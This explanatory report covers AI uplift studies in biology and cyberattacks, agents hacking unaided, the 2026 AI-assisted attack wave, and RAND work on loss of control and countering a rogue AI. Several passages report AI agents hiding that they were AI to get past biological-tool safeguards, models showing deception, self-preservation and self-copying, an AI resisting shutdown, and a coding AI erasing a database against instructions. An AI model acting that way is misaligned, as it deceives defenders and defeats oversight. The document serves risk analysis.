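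In a 2026 essay for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a co-author of the trial wrote that the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. They expected other steps in the attack chain to limit the effect of the uplift.

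### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found reason to doubt that the low completion rates were evidence for the tacit knowledge barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any laboratory work. Those choices required only information, so a good model should have been able to help.

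The original researchers had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 finished the task, so it seemed that most of the others had failed at the hands-on stage. But many of the 56 had asked for several items, including wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person used in the last attempt:

| Stage reached by the AI group | People | Share of the previous stage |
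|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The percentages in the first three transitions are the author's calculations. With the original count, the success rate at the hands-on stage would have been 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. The new count nearly doubles it to 41 percent. Failures that had looked like clumsiness often came from wrong choices made before anyone picked up any equipment, and the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

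If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as actually did (author's calculation). That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the laboratory work. Hands-on work was still the most difficult stage by this count, since 17 of the 29 people who chose correctly failed.

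Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found, and that these models handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might show more uplift. This is plausible, but a higher success rate in the AI group would count as uplift only if it also exceeded the rate among people using only the internet.

In October 2026, another SecureBio team assessed how hard the remaining skills are to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) ranked laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimated that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers can take years. They argued that people who speak of a single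 barrier mix up these different skills, and that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic ones.

Those estimates are based on the team's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years, not on an experiment. They suggest caution about the Active Site result. The trial lasted eight weeks of half-days, near the short end of "weeks to months", so it is weak evidence about what someone could do with a year of practice. But if most attackers would need that long, the authorities would still have time to notice them while they learned.

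### Beginners at a computer

AI helped much more when the whole task was done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

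| Study | People | What they did | Result with AI relative to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | One laboratory task, first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5; no interval reported |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times the completion rate (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Eight sets of computer tasks | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) |

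Beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, which weakens this result. The comparison among beginners is better evidence, although participants knew which group they were in and some had experience testing language models.

Almost 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them, so in those cases the beginners limited the scores.

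The University of Virginia commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from the Active Site and computer-based studies that mental obstacles are falling faster than physical ones. If so, AI has made instructions much easier to find and has perhaps made the lab work slightly easier. The chance of someone producing a working biological weapon has then risen, but the difficulty of the lab work still limits it.

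This limit would matter less if a beginner could plan an experiment with AI and have a laboratory's trained staff or automated equipment carry it out. According to the same commentary, no one has properly tested this case. The beginner would largely avoid the hands-on barrier that appeared in the Active Site trial, and safety would depend much more on the laboratory checking its customers.

### Tests that keep pace with the models

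Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that testing lags behind new models, and that tacit knowledge makes biological risks especially hard to measure. The Active Site trial, for example, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organize, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running, according to METR. The co-author's essay proposes large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies run before each release.

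Those faster tests still mostly assess written plans. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small trial to test whether Beam helped beginners plan hazardous laboratory work more than the existing model Kimi K3 did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the security terms "novice threat actors", uplift and marginal risk to describe the trial's aim. It also acknowledges that the trial did not measure tacit knowledge or laboratory skill and that its results were not statistically significant.

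Neither laboratory trial included people who were already skilled, and Brent and McKelvey complained that existing benchmarks also overlook help for such people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were also more worried about sophisticated attackers.

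In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of risky biological research involving its Claude chatbot. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes the users as scientists. Five cases that one company noticed can't show which group is most dangerous, but they are a reason to test experts as well. Trials with experts are harder to run because, as METR points out, experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

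### When the AI operates the tools

Biologists also use specialized software, for example to predict the shape of a protein, and outsiders often find it hard to use. The Transformer reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, struggled to understand the results from a public protein database. Using these tools is another step in an attack chain where a lack of training could stop someone.

AI agents, models that can operate other software and carry out a series of actions, may remove some of this difficulty. In the RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating biological software. The agents could manage the first interactions, which the researchers said could lower the expertise that a user needs. Getting a program to run does not show that an agent can design something dangerous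 with it, and the researchers called for separate tests of agents' design abilities.

A second RAND team found that safeguards built into biological software did not reliably keep AI agents out, largely because several leading models hid or misrepresented the fact that they were AI systems (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*).

This is hard to reconcile with treating AI as a passive tool. In the 2024 exercise, a person asked a question, read the answer and decided what to do. An agent can choose the software, operate it and respond to obstacles, so the user's own skill may no longer determine whether that step succeeds. The case is still misuse because the person supplies the aim, and researchers can still measure uplift. But defense analysts normally expect deception from the attacker, and here the AI deceived the defender. A threat assessment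 that lists only the user's aims and abilities would leave out that behavior, whether or not the user had asked for it.

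## The 2026 trial of AI help for less skilled cyberattackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, commissioned RAND to test whether chatbots help beginner hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that access to 2025 models generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a simulated attack. The biology studies might suggest a larger effect, since AI helped beginners in those studies much more at a computer than in a laboratory, and hacking needs no laboratory. Four weeks after that paper, four of the same researchers reported that newer AI agents could complete the same attacks almost unaided.

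### Why the institute asked

By 2025, criminals had already used AI for hacking, but it was unclear which kinds of attacker gained most from it. AISI was particularly interested in people less skilled than expert hackers, close to the amateurs in the lowest of RAND's five tiers of cyber operation. Experts can do a lot of damage without AI, but there are few of them. If AI let beginners do the same, the number of capable attackers could rise sharply.

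According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AISI was already describing uplift studies in 2024 as a way to assess how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, so it did not need RAND to introduce the idea. RAND researchers used "uplift" more broadly, for any increase in human performance that comes from AI, while OpenAI had used it for improvements from one model version to the next. "Uplift" figures from the three organizations could therefore measure different things.

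Good experiments were also scarce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticized existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta described a hacking study of 62 of its employees, half of them security experts. Meta counted the other half as novices, although all participants had to be familiar with Linux, an operating system that programmers often control by typing commands. Some of these novices might therefore have counted as technical participants in RAND's trial.

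### How the trial worked

RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Only half of them, chosen at random, could use AI. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, asking for advice and then doing the work themselves.

The tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable practice systems and look for hidden text that proves they succeeded. They covered computer networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. RAND arranged them into three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish, and participants had eight hours.

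Unlike RAND's 2024 exercise on biological attacks, the trial didn't need experts to judge the results, because a participant either found the hidden text or didn't. It also had more than three times as many participants.

RAND sorted participants into skill tiers and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
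|---|---|---|
| Change in completion rate with AI, easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

### How uncertain the results are

A gain of 18 percentage points could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. If the two skill tiers were equally large, with about 39 people in each group, and AI raised the novices' completion rate from 20 to 38 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to +38 points (author's calculation). AI might have made almost no difference or nearly tripled the number of novices who finished.

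The difference between the tiers is even less certain because it combines the errors of two comparisons. If half of the technical participants finished without AI and 55 percent with it, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of error of about 30 points. RAND would have needed roughly 800 participants for a gap that size to be statistically significant (author's calculations). Aguirre and colleagues were right to call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more.

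They noted that the pattern might reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers catch up with stronger ones. Results from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams gained considerably from AI agents, while less skilled teams did worse. The competition was much larger than RAND's trial, with 1,078 teams, but only 120 of them used AI agents, and teams weren't randomly assigned to use them. Neither study shows conclusively whether beginners or experts gain more from AI.

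Too few people finished the harder chains to measure relative uplift well, as in the largest of the laboratory trials in biology. But the result rules out a large absolute gain, since most people with AI would then have finished. The chatbots of 2025 did not enable the average participant to complete a difficult attack in a day.

A small absolute gain in the success rate can still matter to a government if many people attempt attacks. If AI raised the rate from 1 to 3 percent, 300 of 10,000 would-be attackers would succeed instead of 100. RAND's trial was far too small to detect such a change.

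### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. They contrasted it with "execution" uplift, a boost at every step of the attack.

Both kinds of uplift can produce the same overall result. Suppose a chain has five questions. Without AI, 40 percent of novices answer the first, and 70 percent of those who reach each later question answer it.

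| What AI improves | First question | Each later question | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Starting (onboarding) | 80% | 70% | 19% |
| Later steps (execution) | 40% | 83% | 19% |

In this example, both kinds of help almost double the number of people who finish, but defenders would notice different changes. With onboarding uplift, 80 out of 100 novices get past the first question instead of 40, but most of them still fail later, so companies would face many more clumsy attackers. With execution uplift, still only 40 get past the first question, but nearly half of them succeed instead of a quarter.

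RAND based some of its advice on this distinction. It urged AI companies to avoid enabling would-be attackers, and told corporate security teams to patch known flaws and prepare for more persistent attackers. The advice to AI companies is hard to follow because a novice attacker's first questions about hacking look much like a computing student's. Refusing to answer them would also turn away many people who want to learn how to protect systems.

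The motivation part of onboarding uplift may not carry over to real attacks. Volunteers in a trial have little to lose by giving up, so an encouraging chatbot might keep them working when they would otherwise stop. A criminal who expects to make money already has a reason to continue, but a bored teenager trying hacking for an evening may behave much like a volunteer.

### Why comparing only finishers can mislead

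The differences in speed were not statistically significant, and they are harder to interpret than the completion rates. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but the people who finished are not a random sample of their group, and AI can affect who finishes.

Suppose each group has ten novices. Without AI, the two best finish in four hours and the rest fail. With AI, two equally good novices finish in two hours, and three weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in seven. The average time among finishers rises from four hours to five, so AI seems to have slowed people down even though it helped all five finishers.

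The error can also overstate how much AI helps. Suppose that without AI, two people finish in three hours and two in seven, an average of five. In the AI group, the model speeds nobody up, and the two slower people quit after it refuses to answer them. The average among finishers is then three hours, so AI appears to make people about 1.7 times as fast.

RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices could be too high or too low. More novices finished the easiest chain with AI, and if the additional finishers were slow, the figure understates how much time AI saved. Refusals may have made it overstate the saving. A better measure would be the share of each group that had finished after two hours, four hours and so on, because it would include people who never finished.

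The same problem affects the evidence on onboarding. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the AI group at the second question will include people who would not have got that far alone. Their lower success rate could hide the help AI gives with later steps, so the trial may understate execution uplift.

### Refusals slowed people down

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Of those, 40 percent needed three or more follow-ups. That is about one in five participants with AI, or roughly 16 people (author's calculation). Aguirre and colleagues concluded that refusals made participants less efficient.

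As in the 2024 biology exercise, RAND tested models with their safeguards in place, so the results probably understate what people could do with the same models unrestricted. Attackers can also choose a model that refuses less. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that models with downloadable weights matched the hacking ability the best closed models had shown four months earlier. Those open models lacked comparable safeguards. AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare, but more than four months passed between the start of RAND's trial and the publication of its results.

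### When the AI does most of the work

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that carries out the steps itself. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, the agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

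| | Trial with people | Test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Chatbots from 2025 | Agents available in April 2026 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The AI |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them all |

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had been too difficult for beginners. This is plausible, but they did not test it on beginners. Someone with no technical experience might not install the software correctly or recognize that a process was stuck. The researchers acknowledged that installation could still be daunting, but they expected it to become easier quickly, partly because chatbots can help.

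The models were also both newer and working as agents, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. One model used progress that a different model had made on the same system, which made at least one result easier to achieve than on a fresh system.

Even with these reservations, the agent test is better evidence than the human trial about what an attacker could do by mid-2026. Aguirre and colleagues measured how much a chatbot improved a person's work. When an agent does almost all the work, a novice and an expert may get the same result, so the skill tiers do little to predict who is dangerous.

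Researchers could still calculate uplift for agents by comparing people who have an agent with people who don't. On RAND's harder chains, the uplift might be close to 100 percentage points. But measuring what the person contributed would require a third group, in which the agent worked without human help. If people with an agent did no better than the agent alone, a lack of human skill would no longer be an obstacle.

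One of RAND's recommendations from the trial is that policymakers should require AI developers to report how much uplift their models provide. But if companies tested only people using chatbots, they could truthfully report little uplift for a model that can carry out the whole attack as an agent.

### Models that improve faster than trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users. The combination in RAND's trial was already out of date when the results appeared.

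AISI measures how well AI hacks by itself with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the time horizon at 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's previous estimate was eight months. The newest models in RAND's trial dated from August 2025, and the results came out nine months later. At the newer rate, the time horizon would have almost quadrupled in that time (author's calculation). AISI cautions that time horizons are inexact, because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time, yet easily complete others that people find hard.

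Early in 2026, experts still doubted that AI could carry out a long attack alone, which TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end to end cyberattacks without humans* describes as a finding of that year's International AI Safety Report. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every completed run. The network had stronger security than AISI's earlier tests, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model than the GPT-5 in RAND's trial, had failed every time.

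Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also explains why an attacker might find a real company harder to hack than the test network. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error had given the model a head start.

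The lack of defenders is a problem for all of these tests. Sperisen and colleagues called for exercises in which people detect and counter the attack, although these would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. They also pointed out that AI may help defenders, which a test of attackers alone can't measure. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expected attackers to benefit more in the short term because automated defenses were not yet reliable enough.

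### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 3, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of software flaws that AI was helping to uncover. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using agent software designed for authorized security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

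The FBI followed on December 5 with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It described a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks" and campaigns since at least October against organizations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not AI with superhuman intelligence. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

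These warnings don't contradict RAND's trial, which tested older models used as chatbots. They also don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The same criminals may have changed their tools, or new criminals may have joined them. The FBI didn't say how many incidents there were or name any victims. Investigators who have recently learned to recognize AI-assisted attacks will also find more of them, even if the true number stays the same. But two governments reported the same change within two weeks, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks of this kind.

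The British report suggests the main change was in scale. The NCSC said that attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

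An attacker who can try more often can do more harm without getting better at a single attack. Suppose one system in 200 has a particular weakness. A person who can check 50 systems a month will find one with the weakness about every four months. An AI agent that checks 5,000 a month will find about 25 in that month. A trial that recorded only whether each participant could break into one vulnerable system would show no uplift.

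Scale also makes it harder to judge attackers by their methods. Anthropic assigned its maximum risk score to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers had used about as many techniques as medium-risk groups. The campaign stood out because an AI agent had coordinated the steps. Anthropic noted that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attack techniques, did not yet cover this kind of coordination.

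According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks that the FBI described. These were cases of misuse, so officials could still ask who was responsible and what they wanted. But investigators could no longer assume that a skilled attack came from a skilled attacker. Sperisen and colleagues warned that attribution could become even harder if agents build on earlier break-ins that nobody has fully cleaned up, because this would mix the traces of two unrelated attackers.

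## Loss of control as a national security problem and an emergency

RAND's studies of biological attacks, stolen weights and hacking all began with human attackers, but its researchers also studied AI that acts on its own. In 2025, they presented loss of control to the US Senate as a national security problem, examined how governments would handle it as an emergency, and assessed three extreme ways to stop an AI that had already spread around the world. They found that there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response, and that none of the three measures was dependable.

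### Five problems for national security

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on five problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could create for national security. Mitre drew on it in testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee the next month. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans.

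| Problem | What might happen | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A country suddenly gains a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to strike back in cyberspace | States |
| Systemic shifts | AGI changes what makes countries powerful, and those that adopt it well gain influence | States |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI explains to untrained people how to develop dangerous weapons | Mostly non-state actors |
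| Artificial entities | An AGI operates beyond human control and makes decisions with far-reaching consequences | The AI itself |
| Instability | A race to develop AGI leads to fear, miscalculation and perhaps war | States and companies |

Mitre didn't sort the problems by actor, so the last column is an interpretation. AI is the actor in only one of the five, while three mainly concern competition between states, which RAND had studied since the Cold War.

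"Artificial entities" are AI systems with enough autonomy and agency to count as actors. Agency means the ability to choose actions toward a goal without a person directing each one. A chess program chooses its moves but can't act outside the game. Mitre's example was an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its restricted environment and acts across the internet. He warned that such a system could be misaligned and cause unintended harm. In the extreme case, pursuing its objectives would give it a reason to resist being turned off.

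An AI whose goal is to finish a long calculation can't do so once someone switches it off, so almost any goal gives an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival. Mitre cited Yoshua Bengio's 2023 Senate testimony on this point. The Armed Services Committee thus received the safety researchers' central worry largely unchanged, though in only one paragraph.

Others paid more attention to the weapons. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story with RAND's warning about "wonder weapons" in cyberspace. In a video accompanying his testimony, Mitre urged the government to plan for crises such as a loss of control or a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

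In a June 2025 talk, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse, which could make it hard for a government to deal with these two dangers separately. If the United States urged its AI companies to move faster to get a wonder weapon before China, the companies would have less time to find out whether their models were misaligned, and China might speed up too. Slowing down would allow more testing, but a less careful rival might get ahead. Rapid adoption of AGI could help a country through a systemic shift, but it would also put capable models within reach of more nonexperts.

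Part of this conflict depends on how valuable it is to be first. Being first is decisive if AGI produces a wonder weapon. But Mitre, discussing systemic shifts, said that military history suggests adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. A government that believed this could spend longer on safety. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later linked the two concerns, arguing that people can keep their agency alongside advanced AI only if relations between rival powers are stable enough to let them work toward it.

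In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd argued for planning despite disagreement over when AGI might arrive and what it would do. Assuming it would not arrive, they argued, risked leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt" if it did. RAND had started its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative for this reason in December 2023, a month before it published the final results of its first biology exercise. Research on AGI was therefore part of RAND's AI work from early on, rather than a later addition to its studies of misuse.

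### Detecting, escalating and containing

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND Europe examined what governments would need to respond to a loss of control. They defined loss of control as a failure of human oversight, which doesn't require the AI to be hostile. Officials could therefore plan for it without first deciding whether a model can want anything.

A year earlier, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) had treated loss of control as an emergency, listing it as one of three scenarios for which the US government should prepare. It borrowed methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, which are useful models because officials in those fields have to prepare for threats without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

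Somani and colleagues divided the response into detection, escalation and containment. They found serious gaps in all three.

Detection means noticing that an AI has escaped oversight or may soon do so. Researchers had seen warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy themselves. But experts disagreed about which abilities could lead to a loss of control and which signs mattered most. Governments relied mainly on developers to test and monitor their own models, with few outside checks. A model might also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor, because anyone can modify and run them in private.

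In a later RAND exercise, Shamir and colleagues ran simulated crises with European officials in which governments knew only what the developer chose to tell them. The researchers suggested that public funding and government contracts could give officials more leverage to get information.

AI companies had published safety frameworks, but these differed on when to escalate a risk, meaning when to pass a warning to people with the authority to act. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. An engineer who saw a model copying itself might therefore not know whether to tell a manager, the police or the national security staff.

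Containment means stopping the AI from doing more harm. Firewalls, malware detection and other standard security tools remain essential, but the researchers warned that these tools might not be enough. Containment could also fail if an AI gained control of too many resources before anyone noticed.

Delays at one stage therefore make the next stage harder. Suppose that every day an escaped AI doubles the number of computers it runs on. If its developer takes three days to notice and the government takes another four to declare an emergency, the AI will be on 128 times as many computers when containment begins as when it escaped (author's calculation). Better containment tools would help, as would giving developers a number to call and an official the authority to act.

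The researchers recommended a shared definition of loss of control and shared criteria for detecting it, regular drills at AI companies, and protection for employees who report problems. They also asked governments to consider making companies report dangerous incidents and to improve the tracking of computing resources. Many of these measures would also help against human attackers, so governments could justify them without settling the dispute over how likely a loss of control is.

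Legal measures against loss of control might be hard to pass. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US experts in early 2025 about 11 categories of legal and policy measures against catastrophes, including a loss of human control. The experts had little optimism about most of them and became more skeptical over three rounds of questions. The report concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. Without it, emergency plans are more important, because officials may have to respond to a danger that no law has prevented, but plans that depend on mandatory reporting are also harder to carry out.

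### Where to set the threshold

A threshold is hard to set because real emergencies would be rare among many minor failures. Suppose companies report 1,000 cases a year in which an AI acts against instructions, and one is the beginning of a real loss of control. A screening method that catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would produce about 20 false alarms a year, so fewer than one in 20 alarms would be real (author's calculation). Officials who kept answering false alarms might react slowly to a real emergency, but a stricter threshold would be more likely to miss it.

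Officials define loss of control in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, compared several definitions in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. The European Union's code of practice refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding AI that erased a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. That would count as a loss of control under the European definition but not under the Safety Report's, because people easily regained control.

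Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control instead of a single definition. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The boundary between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They got that figure by adjusting for inflation a threshold from a 2011 US assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion.

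This gives officials a boundary like those they already use for hurricanes and cyberattacks. But it can't serve as an alarm, because it measures damage that has already happened or that someone has predicted. An AI that has copied itself onto thousands of computers without yet harming anyone would have caused almost no economic damage.

The evidence behind the three degrees is also thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They plotted the 12 by severity and persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the harm. But they used the same economic estimate for both, so the graph's two axes show the same measurement. Severity and persistence can differ greatly, since a power cut may affect millions of people for an hour, while a hidden AI may be harmless for months and still be very hard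 to remove.

The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cause about $30 billion in damage, far above the lower boundary, so none of them counted as a deviation. Researchers had written about catastrophes in more detail than about the smaller incidents that officials would probably see first.

Such incidents had become a practical concern by September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. It also cited that year's International AI Safety Report, which concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Both can be true, since an AI can escape one company's control without escaping everyone's. Officials still needed a way to decide which incidents were serious enough for a national response.

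### What extinction would require

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined in a 2025 report whether AI could cause human extinction. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, they doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction would help policymakers.

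The RAND team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and resulting winter. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. But the team judged that pathogens were a plausible extinction threat if an AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, though a large secret release of much stronger greenhouse gases might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

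These findings come close to refuting the hypothesis, depending on how strictly one reads the word "conclusively." But Vermeer stressed that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

Vermeer's four requirements for such an AI, from having extinction as its aim to keeping going without people, resemble an attack chain, but any estimate of the chance of meeting all four would depend heavily on whether they are independent. If each had a 20 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, all four would occur together 0.16 percent of the time. But an AI able to take control of factories and weapons would probably also be good at deceiving people and surviving without them. If those three abilities always came together, the figure would be 4 percent, 25 times as high (author's calculations). The 20 percent is only illustrative, since RAND published no such probabilities in Vermeer's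 account.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people. It pointed out that the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. This is a good reason not to assume that taking control would be as hard for an AI as causing extinction. But a German army had already invaded the Netherlands, and an AI would need some equivalent way to enforce its demands.

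Vermeer recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases and improving the detection of new diseases. These measures would also reduce the danger from people, so they would be useful even if no AI ever sought human extinction. They would do much less against an AI that took control by other means. He also supported AI safety research but rejected halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its expected benefits.

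### Last resorts against a rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025), Vermeer asked what the United States could do if prevention failed. He defined a rogue AI as a system responsible for a loss-of-control event, meaning that it operates outside human control and in ways its developers and users did not intend.

Vermeer considered only the most extreme case, in which the AI had spread around the world or was likely to, and authorities had already determined that it posed an imminent and catastrophic danger. His scenario begins after officials have solved the problems of detection and escalation that Somani and colleagues described. He chose three options that could work globally and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He left out cutting power to particular data centers, isolating parts of a network, and trying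 to deter or persuade the AI, although he thought such measures were probably critical to an overall strategy.

The most destructive option was to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, and the large data centers an AI might depend on could have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so it would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI. The explosions would look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate, unless the United States had already convinced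 them of its intentions.

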